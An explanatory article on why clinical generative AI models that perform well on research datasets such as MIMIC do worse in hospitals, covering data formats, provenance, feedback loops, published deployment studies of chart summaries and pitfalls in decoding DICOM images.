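# Why clinical generative models that work on research datasets fail in hospitals: data formats, provenance and feedback

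## What changes when a clinical generative model leaves its research dataset?

A clinical generative model produces new text, images or signals from patient data. Common examples summarize charts, draft imaging reports and write notes of doctors' visits. Developers usually build and test these models on a research dataset, a fixed collection of patient data prepared for study and usually stripped of identifiers. Deployment means running the model on current patients' data in routine care, where a model that scored well on the research dataset often does worse. *Generative AI for Healthcare* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) suggests three reasons. Hospital data arrive in forms the model was not built for, nobody can reliably trace where data and outputs came from, and the model receives no feedback about errors or changes in clinical practice.

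Their account is plausible, but they do not supply the evidence needed to judge how far it is true. Weighing that evidence requires some familiarity with what hospital data look like before and after researchers receive them.

### Models that write and models that score

A chart summary condenses a patient's record, which can run to hundreds of notes and results, into something a doctor can read before seeing the patient. A visit note is a record entry written from the conversation between doctor and patient. A draft imaging report describes a scan for a specialist to correct and sign. In the older design that Chen and colleagues describe, an encoder turns the X-ray or CT scan into a list of numbers and a decoder writes sentences from them. Newer systems do both in one model. Report generators tend to describe too much as normal, and at least one project in their review trained separate components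 for separate diseases to counter this.

Other generative models output images. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) reviews models that remove noise from low-dose CT scans or compute a CT-like image from an MRI scan. It too names invented content and weak performance under unfamiliar imaging conditions as obstacles to clinical use.

A predictive model outputs a score or a class, such as a patient's risk of sepsis, which researchers can check against what later happened to the patient. Generated prose is much harder to check. *The Minimum Information about CLinical Artificial Intelligence Checklist for Generative Modeling Research* (Miao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) separates measures of overlap (how many words the output shares with a reference text) from measures of meaning and of clinical usefulness. Overlap is easy to compute but can mislead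 badly, because "correct" matches most of "not correct". Summaries often have no reference text. Somebody therefore has to read the output beside the patient's record and mark each claim that the record does not support. These claims include hallucinations, which the model invented, and inaccuracies, which the record contradicts.

That labour is probably one reason why much of the firmest evidence about hospital data systems comes from predictive models. This evidence applies only partly to generative models. Both kinds of model depend on the same hospital systems, so a broken data feed can harm either, but in different ways. A missing laboratory value shifts a predictive model's risk score, while a generative model summarising the same record can write a fluent sentence stating that nobody ordered the test.

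### One echocardiogram's route through the hospital

A clinical fact from an echocardiogram, an ultrasound examination of the heart, can pass through many systems and conversions before it reaches a model. This chain is the data path. *Echocardiography Workflow* describes the intended path. It is a specification from Integrating the Healthcare Enterprise (IHE), a body that defines how hospital systems should exchange information.

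A doctor orders a scan in the hospital's ordering system. The cardiology department's scheduling system adds the order to a worklist, and the scanner fetches the patient's details from that list so that nobody has to retype them. The sonographer records clips from different angles, and the scanner sends them to the picture archiving and communication system (PACS), the hospital's store of medical images. Portable scanners connect to the network only now and then, so clips can wait on the scanner before they are sent. The specification requires confirmation that the archive has the clips before the scanner deletes its copy.

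The clips travel as DICOM files, the standard format for medical images. Each file stores the pixels and a header describing how the scanner made them. Orders and patient registrations travel as HL7 messages. Much of the IHE specification consists of mappings between DICOM and HL7.

The sonographer makes measurements on the scanner or a separate workstation, which sends them as structured data to the system where a physician writes the report. The values can change before the final report is issued. Under the American Society of Echocardiography's *Guidelines for the Standardization of Adult Echocardiography Reporting* (Taub, Stainback and colleagues, 2025), a sonographer may fill in a draft, but only a physician may prepare a preliminary report, and only a physician qualified to interpret these studies independently may issue the final one.

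A physician's changes to measurements do not always reach the electronic health record (EHR), the hospital's system for notes, orders, results and codes. According to Taub and colleagues, measurements go to the EHR in DICOM structured reporting files, and local settings determine whether a file contains the average, maximum or minimum of a repeated measurement. They add that few laboratories keep checking these settings. The file may also omit a value that the physician adjusted for the final report. A hospital can therefore hold two different ejection fractions (the share of blood the heart's main pumping chamber pushes out with each beat) for the same scan, one in the report and one in the data.

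The signed report may leave the department as a PDF, and IHE has a separate specification for such "display ready" cardiology reports. A doctor can easily read a PDF on a screen, but software that uses the ejection fraction as a number has to extract it from the document.

The record may go through two more conversions before it reaches a language model. Many hospitals exchange record data through FHIR, a standard that divides the record into typed units such as a medication order or a laboratory result. A language model takes in a sequence of text, so a programmer also has to write code that turns the structured records into sentences or lines, a step called serialisation. An ejection fraction might become "LVEF 55%, 3 March, final report" or just "LVEF 55". The programmer decides how much detail to keep, how to order the entries and what to drop when the record is too long.

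### What the research team receives

Researchers seldom work directly with hospital data systems. *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* (2023) explains that hospital data usually sit in archives that were not designed for research. Researchers often cannot access these archives, so someone has to export the data for them. MIMIC (Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care) is a widely used export, and its makers document unusually well how they processed the data.

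Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues (2024) built *MIMIC-IV* from two systems at a single Boston hospital, the hospital-wide EHR and a separate system for intensive care. They included all 364,627 people admitted to the emergency department or an intensive care unit between 2008 and 2022. They merged tables, removed the audit trails (the logs of who changed an entry and when), replaced identifiers and exported the result as comma-delimited files. They also moved each patient's dates by a random offset into the years 2100 to 2200. This preserves the intervals within a patient's record, but researchers can't directly compare dates between patients. Two people admitted in "2130" may have come to the hospital in different years, and researchers can place each of them only within a three-year band.

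Research datasets can contain errors, just as hospital records do. Johnson and colleagues deliberately left MIMIC-IV uncleaned, and implausible values remain in it. The dataset also keeps some information about where the data came from, since its files separate the two source systems and include coded identifiers for the staff who entered the data. But the export loses the record's history. A developer sees the value that stood at the time of export without the revisions behind it, and cannot line patients up by month to see what happened when the hospital changed a protocol.

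Echocardiogram research data are even further removed from live hospital data. *MIMIC-IV-Echo* (Gow, Pollard and colleagues, 2026) provides 524,137 DICOM files from 7,228 studies, or about 73 per study. All the images were taken between 2017 and 2019 on three scanner models, all made by General Electric. Limits on storage and processing kept the team from extracting every eligible study, so they went through the patients in random order, which guards against selecting only interesting cases. They deleted the manufacturer's private header fields and dropped any study in which text inside the images identified a patient. The cardiologists' written reports are to follow in a separate release, so the dataset does not yet include the text needed to train a model to write reports.

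The measurements in the same collection cover far more studies, 206,488 from 2008 to 2022, but no identifier in the source data links a set of measurements to a set of images. Gow and colleagues instead matched them by time, allowing a gap of up to two days, and found measurements for about 99% of the image files. The laboratory also changed its reporting system during this period. One system recorded ejection fraction under the names "lvef" and "lvef_upper", the other under "biplane_lvef" and "lvef_3d". If a column is empty, the measurement may therefore still have been taken and recorded under another name.

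Other collections are narrower. EchoNet-Dynamic, from Stanford University, contains 10,030 videos from 2016 to 2018, all taken from the same angle, then cropped, masked and shrunk to 112 by 112 pixels. Researchers use it mainly for predictive models that estimate heart function, and a senior reader has already verified the measurements that come with each video.

In MIMIC-IV-Echo, too, clinicians had reviewed the measurements and corrected them where necessary before finalising them. A model that drafts reports in a hospital has to run before the physician signs, when the final measurements do not yet exist. If its developers trained and tested it on finalised values, they gave it better input than it will get in use, and handling file formats correctly will not fix that.

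Research datasets contain a selection of patients as well as files. *Subgroup Validity in Machine Learning for Echocardiogram Data* (2025) examines six open echocardiogram datasets and finds too few patients from many racial and ethnic groups to determine whether models work equally well for them. The paper is about models that interpret images, but a model trained on the same images to write reports would have the same gap.

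### Provenance, feedback loops and dataset shift

Provenance is a record of where data or an output came from, what was done to it, and which person or model version did it. For example, a physician may change the ejection fraction that a sonographer recorded. If a summary then quotes the sonographer's number, a doctor reading it without provenance cannot tell which of the two numbers it is.

In a feedback loop, errors, corrections and outcomes seen in use lead to changes in the model or its data. Without one, a cardiologist can delete the same wrong sentence from every draft for a year while the model keeps producing it.

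Dataset shift is a difference between the data a model was built on and the data it receives. The renamed columns in Boston could cause a summariser that looks for "lvef" to report that no ejection fraction is available. Shift can also come from the equipment and the person using it. According to *MIMIC-IV-ECHO-Ext-LVVOLUMES-A4C-ROI*, a dataset derived from the Boston images, models developed on laboratory-grade echocardiograms frequently fail on ultrasound that clinicians perform at the bedside. This observation is about image analysis and does not directly concern report writing.

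Format, provenance and feedback problems overlap. Renaming a column immediately creates a format problem. It is also a provenance problem if nobody recorded the change, and a feedback problem if doctors notice the missing number but have no one to report it to.

### Where the three-part diagnosis comes from

Chen and colleagues give the example of a model that writes echocardiography summaries from images and waveforms. They suggest that it "may perform well on a local research dataset" but then fail in deployment because of incompatible formats, unreliable provenance tracking or the lack of feedback loops to keep up with changing protocols. The example is hypothetical, and they name no hospital, model or error rate. The use is realistic, though, since Taub and colleagues mention a few studies in which language models summarised echocardiographic findings. They list hallucinations and variation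 between healthcare settings among the problems still to solve.

The example reflects three broader challenges. The first is fragmentation, which covers incompatible formats and also data that are missing, labelled differently or out of order in time. Chen and colleagues trace its effects through the whole system. A search component may fetch laboratory results without the matching scan, leaving the model with incomplete information. Inconsistent annotation distorts the model's internal representation of the data. Missing time links can produce a summary in which a treatment comes before its prescription, an error that a reviewer could look for.

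Their second challenge is weak management of data over its lifetime. They write that most institutions collect a dataset, clean it once and freeze it for training, with no routine for versioning, quality audits or renewal. This category also includes missing provenance and the failure to update old data when a protocol or labelling rule changes. In the echocardiography example, however, changing protocols came under feedback. The categories overlap, so it is hard to say what share of failures each cause explains.

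The remaining challenge is that data flow into the model and almost nothing flows back. Chen and colleagues cite assessments of two intensive care databases, eICU and MIMIC-III (the predecessor of MIMIC-IV), in which corrections to records spread only partially or after delays that often exceeded several months. They call these hospital data networks, but both are research databases, so the delays are better evidence of how slowly a research copy catches up with its hospital than of what a model on a live feed would receive.

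The proposed remedy is SAGE-Health, a design for a hospital-wide system with three layers. The first, a shared store, would keep the original records and searchable versions of them. The second would choose and adapt models, and the third would use software agents to divide up each task and check the result. Provenance tracking would link every output to its source data, processing steps and consent records, and clinicians' corrections would go back into the store.

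Chen and colleagues do not report deploying the system. Their case studies use chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, a research dataset from the same Boston hospital. In one, a clinician corrects a reading of suspected pneumonia to atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung. The system relabels and reindexes the case, and when it processes the same image again, it drafts a report of atelectasis. This shows that a correction can reach the data the model draws on, but because the test reuses the corrected image, it doesn't show whether the next patient's report would improve.

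### What would count as evidence

A drop in performance after deployment would not by itself confirm the diagnosis, because it can have other causes. Miao and colleagues warn that almost all publicly available datasets have ended up in the training data of generative models. A model may score well on such a dataset partly because it memorized the data, and its score will then fall in a hospital however good the data path is. Access to MIMIC requires an application and a data use agreement, which should reduce this risk but not remove it. Miao and colleagues also note that the version of a commercial model may change without warning, in which case the output could get worse even if the hospital's data stayed the same.

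To support this diagnosis, investigators need to trace failures to their causes. They could, for example, trace an unsupported claim in a summary to a renamed column or a preliminary value that the physician later replaced. It would be even better to run one model on the same patients twice, once from the live feed and once from a carefully prepared export, and compare the errors. Hospitals can do this without risk to patients in a silent trial, which runs the model on live data while hiding its output from clinicians.

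A suspected cause should also be tested by repairing it and checking whether results improve. If a renamed column caused the errors, mapping the old name to the new one should reduce them when the model, patients and reviewers stay the same. If the error rate doesn't change, the fault was real but something else was limiting the model's performance. Provenance should instead be judged by how many wrong sentences staff catch and how long they take to find the source, because recording where a sentence came from doesn't make it true.

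## How do these models perform once they are in live use?

Hospitals have adopted clinical generative models faster than researchers have measured them in use. Epic, a leading EHR vendor, has a tool that drafts replies to patients' messages. More than 150 health systems use it, and it produces about a million drafts a month, according to IdemLabs' *Activated Not Audited* (2026), a white paper that argues for third-party evaluation. Few studies have evaluated such tools in real wards and clinics, and most of the useful ones date from 2025 and 2026.

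### What the study counts include

Of 4,609 peer-reviewed studies of language models in medicine published between January 2022 and September 2025, only 19 were prospective randomized trials, which assign patients or clinicians by chance to work with or without the model and then follow what happens. *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine* (Chen, Alyakin and colleagues, 2026) produced this count, using language models to help sort the studies, and *Deep learning and generative AI for medical imaging and clinical decision support* (Babu, Nehemiah and colleagues, 2026) cites it. Chen's group is not the one that proposed the three-part diagnosis. Simulated scenarios were used in 1,857 of the studies, exam-style tasks in 1,704, and real patient data in 1,048. The 19 trials belong to this last, more realistic group and make up less than 2% of it. At least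 a quarter of all the studies had a sample smaller than 30.

The figure of 1,048 is better read as an upper limit on the number of live studies, because real patient data can come from an archive. A team that runs a model over MIMIC-IV notes on its own server is using real patient data, but no patient's care depends on the output. The true number of live studies is probably far lower.

*Large language models in real-world clinical workflows* (Artsi, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) used much stricter criteria, including only peer-reviewed studies of language models used in live clinical workflows. Its search, which ran to April 2025, found four. One model extracted data from records at a Chinese hospital, another helped with outpatient reception, a third supported group therapy and the last drafted replies to patients' messages. None summarized charts or drafted imaging reports.

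The extraction model was right on 98.72% of structured medication data but only 77.13% of free text, so its overall accuracy would have depended on the mix of records it received. In the messaging study, clinicians used an average of 20% of the drafts and reported a lighter task load, but the time they spent on messages did not change significantly. Artsi and colleagues may have missed some deployments because their search relied on phrases such as "clinical implementation" and "workflow integration". Their search also closed before the larger studies of summaries came out.

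### ChatEHR at Stanford

*Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed public account of a clinical generative model in routine use. In January 2024, Stanford Medicine gave its staff a secure web application with a choice of language models. Staff had to copy and paste from the chart, which limited its use for tasks that needed a long history. Its successor, ChatEHR, puts the patient's record directly into the model's context window, the text a model can take in at once. It splits records that are too long and processes the pieces in parallel.

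Clinicians use ChatEHR in two forms. An automation applies a fixed prompt to a fixed kind of data, for example to screen a list of inpatients for possible transfer to another unit. In the open-ended chat interface, a clinician opens a tab inside the EHR, chooses which types of data and what period to include, and types a question.

Shah and colleagues piloted two automations between February and October 2024. The first used one year of notes to write a patient history before each visit to an ear, nose and throat clinic. Over six weeks, it wrote histories for 29 patients of three physicians, and two-thirds were usable. The second drafted end-of-shift summaries for nurses looking after patients with acute chest pain. Six nurses judged the drafts for correctness, completeness, conciseness and potential harm, and one-eighth were usable.

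The inputs may explain part of the difference. The clinic summaries drew on notes that clinicians had already written as prose. The nursing summaries drew on medications, measurements and flowsheets (the grids in which nurses chart observations), so the model had to select what mattered from many short entries. That would fit the first part of Chen, Liu and colleagues' diagnosis, that data arrive in forms the model was not built for. But the tasks, the judges and the standard for a usable summary also differed, and Shah and colleagues report only that the nursing drafts needed significant refinement of the prompt and the context given to the model. Nobody tested the effect of format by rerunning the nursing task with the same facts written as prose.

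The chat interface had 15 users in January 2025 and about 150 by June. On September 9 Stanford opened it to all its physicians and advanced practice providers, about 7,000 people, and asked them to watch a training video first. By early December 1,075 people had watched it and become routine users. Shah Lab's *ChatEHR* page lists more than 3,400 active users and 150,000 sessions as of July 2026, but the published error rates cover only the pilot and the first three months after launch.

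Summaries were the most common request. Shah and colleagues sampled 10% of the conversations between September 9 and December 1, 2025, and the sample contained 719 summaries. On average, a summary had 2.33 unsupported claims (0.73 hallucinations and 1.60 inaccuracies). About half the summaries had one unsupported claim or none, so the other half must have averaged at least 3.7.

Inaccuracies were more than twice as common as hallucinations, so in most of these cases the model misstated something in the record. When the team manually reviewed errors from the pilot, they mostly found events in the wrong order, confused numbers such as laboratory values, actions attributed to the wrong person, and misread care plans, such as a lung workup described as a heart workup. One would expect wrong order and wrong attribution if dates and authors were lost or blurred before reaching the model. But a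 language model can also muddle dates it receives in plain text, and the error counts do not separate these two causes.

### How Stanford checked the claims

Checking 719 summaries by hand against records that sometimes span years was impractical, so the team automated it. Their software splits each summary and the patient's record into overlapping pieces of 500 characters. It converts each piece into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. For each piece of the summary, it retrieves up to 200 of the most similar pieces of the record. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then checks whether the retrieved text supports every clinically relevant fact in that piece of the summary and gives an explanation of one or two sentences. Finally, a language model uses these explanations to sort the unsupported facts into hallucinations and inaccuracies and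 to rate how much harm the summary could do if nobody corrected it.

This procedure can err in both directions. If the sentence that supports a claim is not among the fetched pieces, the checker will mark a true claim as unsupported. Two hundred pieces of 500 characters contain at most 100,000 characters, or very roughly 25,000 tokens (the word fragments in which language models process text), while about two-thirds of the live queries drew on more than 120,000 tokens. The procedure can also undercount mistakes, because a short explanation for a piece with several mistakes may mention only some of them, and the later step may not add any that the first one missed.

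The checker is also fairly strict. It counts turning a "probable" diagnosis into a definite one as an inaccuracy, along with naming the wrong author of a note. These mistakes vary widely in how much they matter to a patient, but Shah and colleagues give neither the harm ratings nor a rate of agreement between the checker and clinicians for these summaries. The 2.33 figure is therefore most useful for tracking ChatEHR over time with the same checker. It is less reliable as an estimate of how many mistakes a doctor would find or how many are dangerous.

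Shah and colleagues also concluded that benchmarks, fixed sets of test tasks with a scoring rule, were not enough to monitor the chat interface. They still used results from MedHELM, a collection of 37 medical benchmarks organized around 121 tasks, to help choose models. For each new automation, they build a small benchmark from real records and answers that clinicians have agreed on, and they rerun it whenever a vendor updates or retires the underlying model.

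This works because an automation does one known thing. In the chat interface people can ask anything, and the team found 849 clusters when it grouped the queries by medical purpose. Only ten of the 20 most common tasks matched a task in the MedHELM scheme, so even a model with a good benchmark score was untested on much of its actual use. *Lessons from deploying the ChatEHR system at Stanford Medicine*, the short version in *Nature Medicine*, repeats the conclusion that clinician-driven interactions need new monitoring methods.

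Shah and colleagues' finding is about coverage. They do not report that a model scored well on a benchmark and then did worse on the same task in the hospital, although their conclusion could easily be quoted as if they did.

Fixed tasks are easier to follow after launch. Clinicians agreed with 81% of the system's suggestions of patients for hospice care and 77.9% of its suggestions for joint medical care of surgical patients. The output that matters here is closer to a predictive model's, since the system either flags a patient or doesn't, and a clinician reviewing the case can quickly agree or disagree. The figures cover only the patients the system flagged, so they don't measure how many suitable patients it missed.

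### Epic's inpatient summaries

Stanford built its own system, but most hospitals that use AI get it from their EHR vendor. Bodanki and colleagues evaluated one such product, Epic's inpatient summary tool, across a seven-hospital health system. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) reports the results of their preprint. Bodanki's team collected 706 summaries from 445 hospital encounters and built an AI detector that breaks each summary into single facts and checks them. The detector flagged 11.79% of the facts as hallucinations.

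The 11.79% figure depends on the detector's accuracy. Bodanki and colleagues developed the detector on 30 of the summaries and validated it on five others, which contained 295 facts. It agreed with physicians on all but nine of these facts (96.95%). The 11.79% comes from the remaining 671 summaries, which contained 40,452 facts that no physician had to adjudicate.

Agreement of 97% is less reassuring than it looks when most facts are correct. If about 12% of facts are unsupported, a detector that never flagged anything would still agree with physicians 88% of the time. It is more useful to compare the disagreement, about 3%, with the rate being estimated. If the same pattern held throughout, the true rate would be nearer 9% if all the disagreements were false alarms, and nearer 15% if they were all misses. Five summaries are also a very small sample of patients. Facts in one summary share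 an author, a set of notes and often a disease, so 295 facts from five summaries provide much less information than 295 facts from 295 patients would. The detector might do worse on long surgical stays, for example, and a validation set of this size could easily fail to include one.

The result is still useful, because even at 9% a typical summary, with an average of about 60 facts, would contain several flagged ones. But Yesil Science's statement that nearly one in eight facts "was fabricated" is more certain than the detector's validation justifies.

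The tool also used a mean of only 5.8% of the notes available for each patient. Yesil Science criticizes this as cherry-picking, but it may be partly deliberate. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* describes an earlier Epic summary tool at UC San Diego Health, intended for clinics and emergency departments. That version selected only hospital discharge summaries, emergency physicians' notes and outpatient physicians' notes, and was limited to 8,192 tokens of input and output combined. It is unclear whether Epic also restricted the inpatient tool's choice of notes by design, and how far that would explain the 5.8% figure.

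Even a deliberate rule for selecting notes could be a bad one. Hospital notes are very repetitive because staff copy yesterday's note and change a few lines, so a small selection could contain nearly everything a doctor needs, but it could also leave out the one consultation that changed the diagnosis. The percentage of notes selected doesn't show which of these happened. To find out, somebody would have to list the facts that mattered in each stay and check which of them appeared only in notes that the tool left out.

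Bodanki and colleagues also compared 385 pairs of original and regenerated summaries. The two versions had identical wording in 32.7% of pairs and the same meaning in 37.9%. Pairs with identical wording presumably make up most of the second group, in which case a change of wording nearly always came with a change of meaning. A difference in meaning need not be a contradiction, since one version may mention a past operation that the other omits. But what a doctor learns about the patient still depends on which version she reads. The variation also makes evaluation harder, because a reviewer who checks one summary has not checked the next one from the same chart.

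The clinicians in the study seem to have reached a similar conclusion. Of those surveyed, 97.8% found the tool easy to use, but only 45.9% were comfortable relying on it with little verification, and only 45.3% expected it to make them more efficient.

### Drafts compared with physicians' own

The error rates from Stanford and from Epic's inpatient tool lack a human baseline. Physicians also make mistakes in their summaries, which they write at the end of long shifts. Two studies have compared AI drafts with physicians' text for the same admissions. Both covered the "hospital course", the part of a discharge summary that recounts what happened during the stay.

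*Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record-Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025) compared hospital course summaries written by physicians with those from a language model inside the EHR, using 100 general medicine admissions to NYU Langone Health from December 2023. Ten resident physicians spent ten minutes with the record and then had three minutes to improve each summary, without knowing whether a physician or the model had written it. They changed 31.5% of the AI text and 44.8% of the physicians' text. Their edits altered the meaning of the AI summaries by 2.4%, compared with 4.9% for the physicians' summaries.

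Senior hospital physicians then compared the edited versions. They found that those that started as AI drafts were more complete and about equally concise and cohesive, but contained more confabulations (the study's word for invented content). Overall scores did not differ significantly.

The seniors were judging text that a resident had already corrected, so a doctor who had just read the chart had left in the extra confabulations. The residents probably edited less partly because the drafts needed less work and partly because the errors were harder to notice. The time limits were artificial, and a resident with 15 minutes might have caught more errors, but many residents do not have that long.

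William Small, the lead author, discusses automation bias, the tendency to trust polished machine output and overlook its mistakes, in Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'*. The residents in the experiment did not know which texts came from the machine, so respect for computers cannot explain much of what happened. Fluent, confident prose may be enough to make readers overlook mistakes. After the study, NYU Langone linked every fact in an AI summary to its source note and planned a randomized trial that would turn the tool on for only some clinicians.

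*Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues, 2026) reports a more favorable result from the University Medical Centre Groningen in the Netherlands. The study compared 292 pairs of summaries from a single week in April 2025. Each pair had one summary written by a physician and one generated by Epic's drafting tool with OpenAI's GPT-4o model. Two clinicians scored the summaries in each pair from 1 to 5 for completeness, correctness and conciseness, without knowing which was which. The median total was 14 out of 15 for both physicians and the model. Physicians scored slightly higher on completeness and the model slightly higher on conciseness, as might be expected given that its summaries averaged 124 words and the physicians' averaged 204.

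The clinicians distinguished more clearly between the model's summaries and the physicians' when Mehri and colleagues asked whether they would trust a summary for routine use. Both reviewers trusted 95.5% of the physicians' summaries and 85.3% of the model's. Both rejected nine of the model's summaries and none of the physicians'. In 20 cases the model's summary scored 2 or less for completeness, most often because it left out part of the clinical course or the plan for further management.

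The reviewers found no hallucinations, a very different result from those in New York and Stanford, but they could not see the patients' records. Without the record, a reader can notice a statement that is medically odd or contradicts another sentence, but cannot tell that a plausible drug dose is wrong. Mehri and colleagues defend the arrangement by arguing that a family doctor who receives a discharge summary is often in the same position. That makes it a fair test of how a summary reads to its recipient, but a weak one of whether the summary is true. Scores also clustered near the top of the scale, which makes differences hard to detect.

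The tool was also not yet in routine use. The hospital switched it on only for the study and disabled editing so that reviewers saw exactly what the model had produced. In the live version, doctors must review and edit the text. Only about 300 of the week's 1,065 discharges had a finalized physician's letter to compare with, and the team excluded six cases because the tool failed to generate a summary. Excluding those six is reasonable in a study of writing quality, but an assessment of the tool on a ward would need to count them as failures.

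In another study, of 100 encounters at the University of California, San Francisco, a language model made more errors than physicians overall, particularly omissions and inaccuracies. However, physicians' narratives were just as likely as the model's to contain hallucination-type errors, according to the passage quoted in Healthcare Innovation's *Researchers*. The investigators suggest that physicians may have known things that nobody had written down. For example, a doctor who spoke to the patient's daughter that morning can write a true sentence that a reviewer with only the record could not tell from an invention. The model has only the record, so equal rates of unsupported claims need not mean equal rates of false ones.

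### Why the error rates cannot be ranked

These results can't reliably show which system is best, even when they are converted to the same unit. Stanford's figure is 2.33 unsupported claims per summary, while the figure for Epic's inpatient tool is 11.79% of facts. With about 60 facts per summary, Epic's figure comes to roughly seven flagged facts per summary, three times Stanford's number.

The Stanford checker described what was wrong with pieces of text, while the Epic detector checked each fact separately, which gives it more chances to find errors. The patients differed, and so did the requests, because ChatEHR users choose the data and write the question. Longer summaries also have more room for errors, so writing less can lower the number of errors per summary. Measuring errors as a percentage of facts avoids this problem, but adding statements that are unlikely to be wrong can lower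 that percentage. Neither measure penalizes a summary for leaving out something important.

The choice of checker may matter more than any of this. The Dutch reviewers, working without the record, found no hallucinations in 292 summaries, while ChatEHR's automated checker, which searches the record, found 0.73 per summary. The tools did different jobs, but part of that gap could come from the information each checker had. MedAgentBrief, another Stanford tool, drafts and refines each summary and then checks it for hallucinations, according to epocrates. An error count for its output would therefore measure the writing and the built-in check together. Artsi and colleagues ran into the same difficulty with their four studies, whose denominators, time windows and units varied too much for the results to be pooled.

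### Before and after deployment

Comparisons within one system avoid much of this trouble, and the claim of a gap between research and hospital performance requires them. ChatEHR provides the closest example. Before the wide launch, Shah and colleagues had used the same checking procedure on 447 summaries from July 2025. These averaged 2.49 unsupported claims (0.74 hallucinations and 1.75 inaccuracies), and 44% had one or none. After the launch, the average was 2.33. Performance therefore held steady or improved slightly as the system spread from a small group of early users to a much larger one. The difference is small enough to be chance, and the users, their questions and possibly the mix of models had changed.

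Both samples, however, come from clinicians asking about real patients through the hospital's own EHR, so the comparison is between a small deployment and a large one. It shows that errors need not become more common when a system reaches more people, but it doesn't show how much performance was lost between the research dataset and the first use with real patients.

Each of the other studies measured performance either before routine use or during it, but not both. Bodanki and colleagues measured Epic's inpatient tool in use, without a matching result from a prepared dataset. The Dutch study provides a baseline from before routine use, and its team is now studying what happens when doctors edit the drafts. If reviewers score the edited text on the same scales, the team will be able to compare the two stages, although the later scores will also reflect the doctors' editing.

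We have to look to an older predictive model for a clear case of a model doing worse in a hospital than its developer had reported. Epic's sepsis model scores inpatients for their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it before there was much independent evidence of how well it worked. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine and found an area under the curve of 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported. This measure is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen case of sepsis higher than a randomly chosen stay without it, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. The model missed about two-thirds of the patients with sepsis while raising alerts on 18% of all hospitalized patients.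 Part of the drop may reflect a different definition of sepsis rather than a fault in the hospital's data. The case shows that a vendor's figures can fail to hold up at a customer's hospital and that years can pass before anyone checks, but it doesn't provide an estimate of how large the gap is for generative models.

The evidence shows that errors are common when clinical generative models are in live use, but not how much worse the models became on leaving the research dataset. A procedure Stanford already uses for its automations could help. The team periodically extracts some of the benchmark patients' records again and compares the new data with the original to catch failed retrievals and changes in how staff document care. Running the model on both versions and counting the errors in each would directly measure how a change in the data path affects the model's error rate. Shah and colleagues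 describe the extraction but do not report results from such a comparison.

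## How do image and signal formats break a model that worked on research files?

An image model takes in an array of numbers of a fixed size and range, which other software has to build from the DICOM files in the hospital's archive. For a research dataset, somebody usually did most of this conversion once, before release, and could inspect the result, but a hospital's software has to do it for every patient, usually with nobody checking.

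BraTS (Brain Tumor Segmentation), the standard family of datasets in brain-tumor research, provides the same kinds of MRI scan for each patient. Its curators aligned each patient's scans with one another, resampled them to one-millimeter cubic voxels (3D pixels) and digitally removed the skull, leaving the brain on a background of exact zeros. Hospital MRI scans include the skull, scalp and eyes. Their slices are often several millimeters thick, and a patient's scans may not line up because the patient moved between them.

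*A Comprehensive Review of Artificial Intelligence for Brain Tumor Analysis* (Haj Qasem, Al Sariera and colleagues, 2026) found that most reported results are based on public benchmarks, mainly BraTS, and that performance often drops substantially at other institutions. Most of the models reviewed are predictive rather than generative. Another hospital has different patients and scanners as well as different files, and any of these could contribute to the drop.

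### Choosing the series and decoding the pixels

A hospital imaging study consists of one or more series of related images. A single CT examination may include a quick positioning image, thick and thin slices of the same region, and scans from before and after an injection of contrast dye. In the BraTS research dataset, the file name identifies the type of scan, but hospital software has to determine the type from the DICOM header, where the relevant entry may be wrong or empty.

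*A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025) reports that most of the images used to develop its report-drafting model had no header entry showing whether the X-ray was taken from the side or from the front or back. The developers trained a separate classifier to identify the view, using images that did have the entry, and it was right 99.4% of the time on patients held back for testing. But those test images also had the entry, and machines that leave it blank may produce images that look different. The raw data also contained all-black and all-white images, pure noise and X-rays of other body parts. Developers can delete such files from a research dataset, but a hospital reporting system needs a rule for handling them when they arrive.

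Once the software has the right series, it must decode the pixels. If the archive compressed them, the software needs the matching decoder. DICOM pixels use 12 to 16 bits, according to *ABRA* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that work with radiology software. That allows 4,096 to 65,536 levels of gray, compared with 256 in an ordinary 8-bit picture.

A header entry also specifies whether low pixel values are dark or bright. In files marked MONOCHROME1, low values are bright, so software that ignores the entry turns the X-ray into a photographic negative. *MIRROR* (2026), which describes a system for drafting radiology reports, warns that developers who ignore the entry train a model, without noticing, on images no radiologist would recognize.

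Users of a prepared dataset may never need to deal with these format differences. *ReXGradient-160K* (2025), a large collection of chest X-rays with reports, provides PNG files in which the MONOCHROME1 images have already been inverted, every image's pixel values stretched to the same 16-bit range, and the images shrunk to 25% of their original dimensions. A developer can train a report-writing model on these files without opening a DICOM header, but a hospital that wants to use the model has to reproduce every processing step.

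### A CT pixel that turns white

CT measures how strongly tissue absorbs X-rays. The results are in Hounsfield units, on a scale where water is 0 and air is about −1,000. Scanners often store these results as positive whole numbers, and the header contains a slope and an intercept for converting them back:

Hounsfield units = stored value × slope + intercept

With a slope of 1 and an intercept of −1,024, a stored value of 1,064 becomes 40 Hounsfield units, which is typical of brain tissue. Windowing then selects the range of values to spread between black and white. In a window from 0 to 80, a common choice for the brain, 40 is mid-gray.

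If the software skips the rescaling, it places 1,064 in a window that ends at 80, and the pixel turns white. Almost everything else in the head turns the same white, including fluid, brain, fresh blood and bone, because even water has a stored value of 1,024. Only the air stays dark. If one program has already applied the slope and intercept and the next applies them again, the pixel comes out at −984 and turns black.

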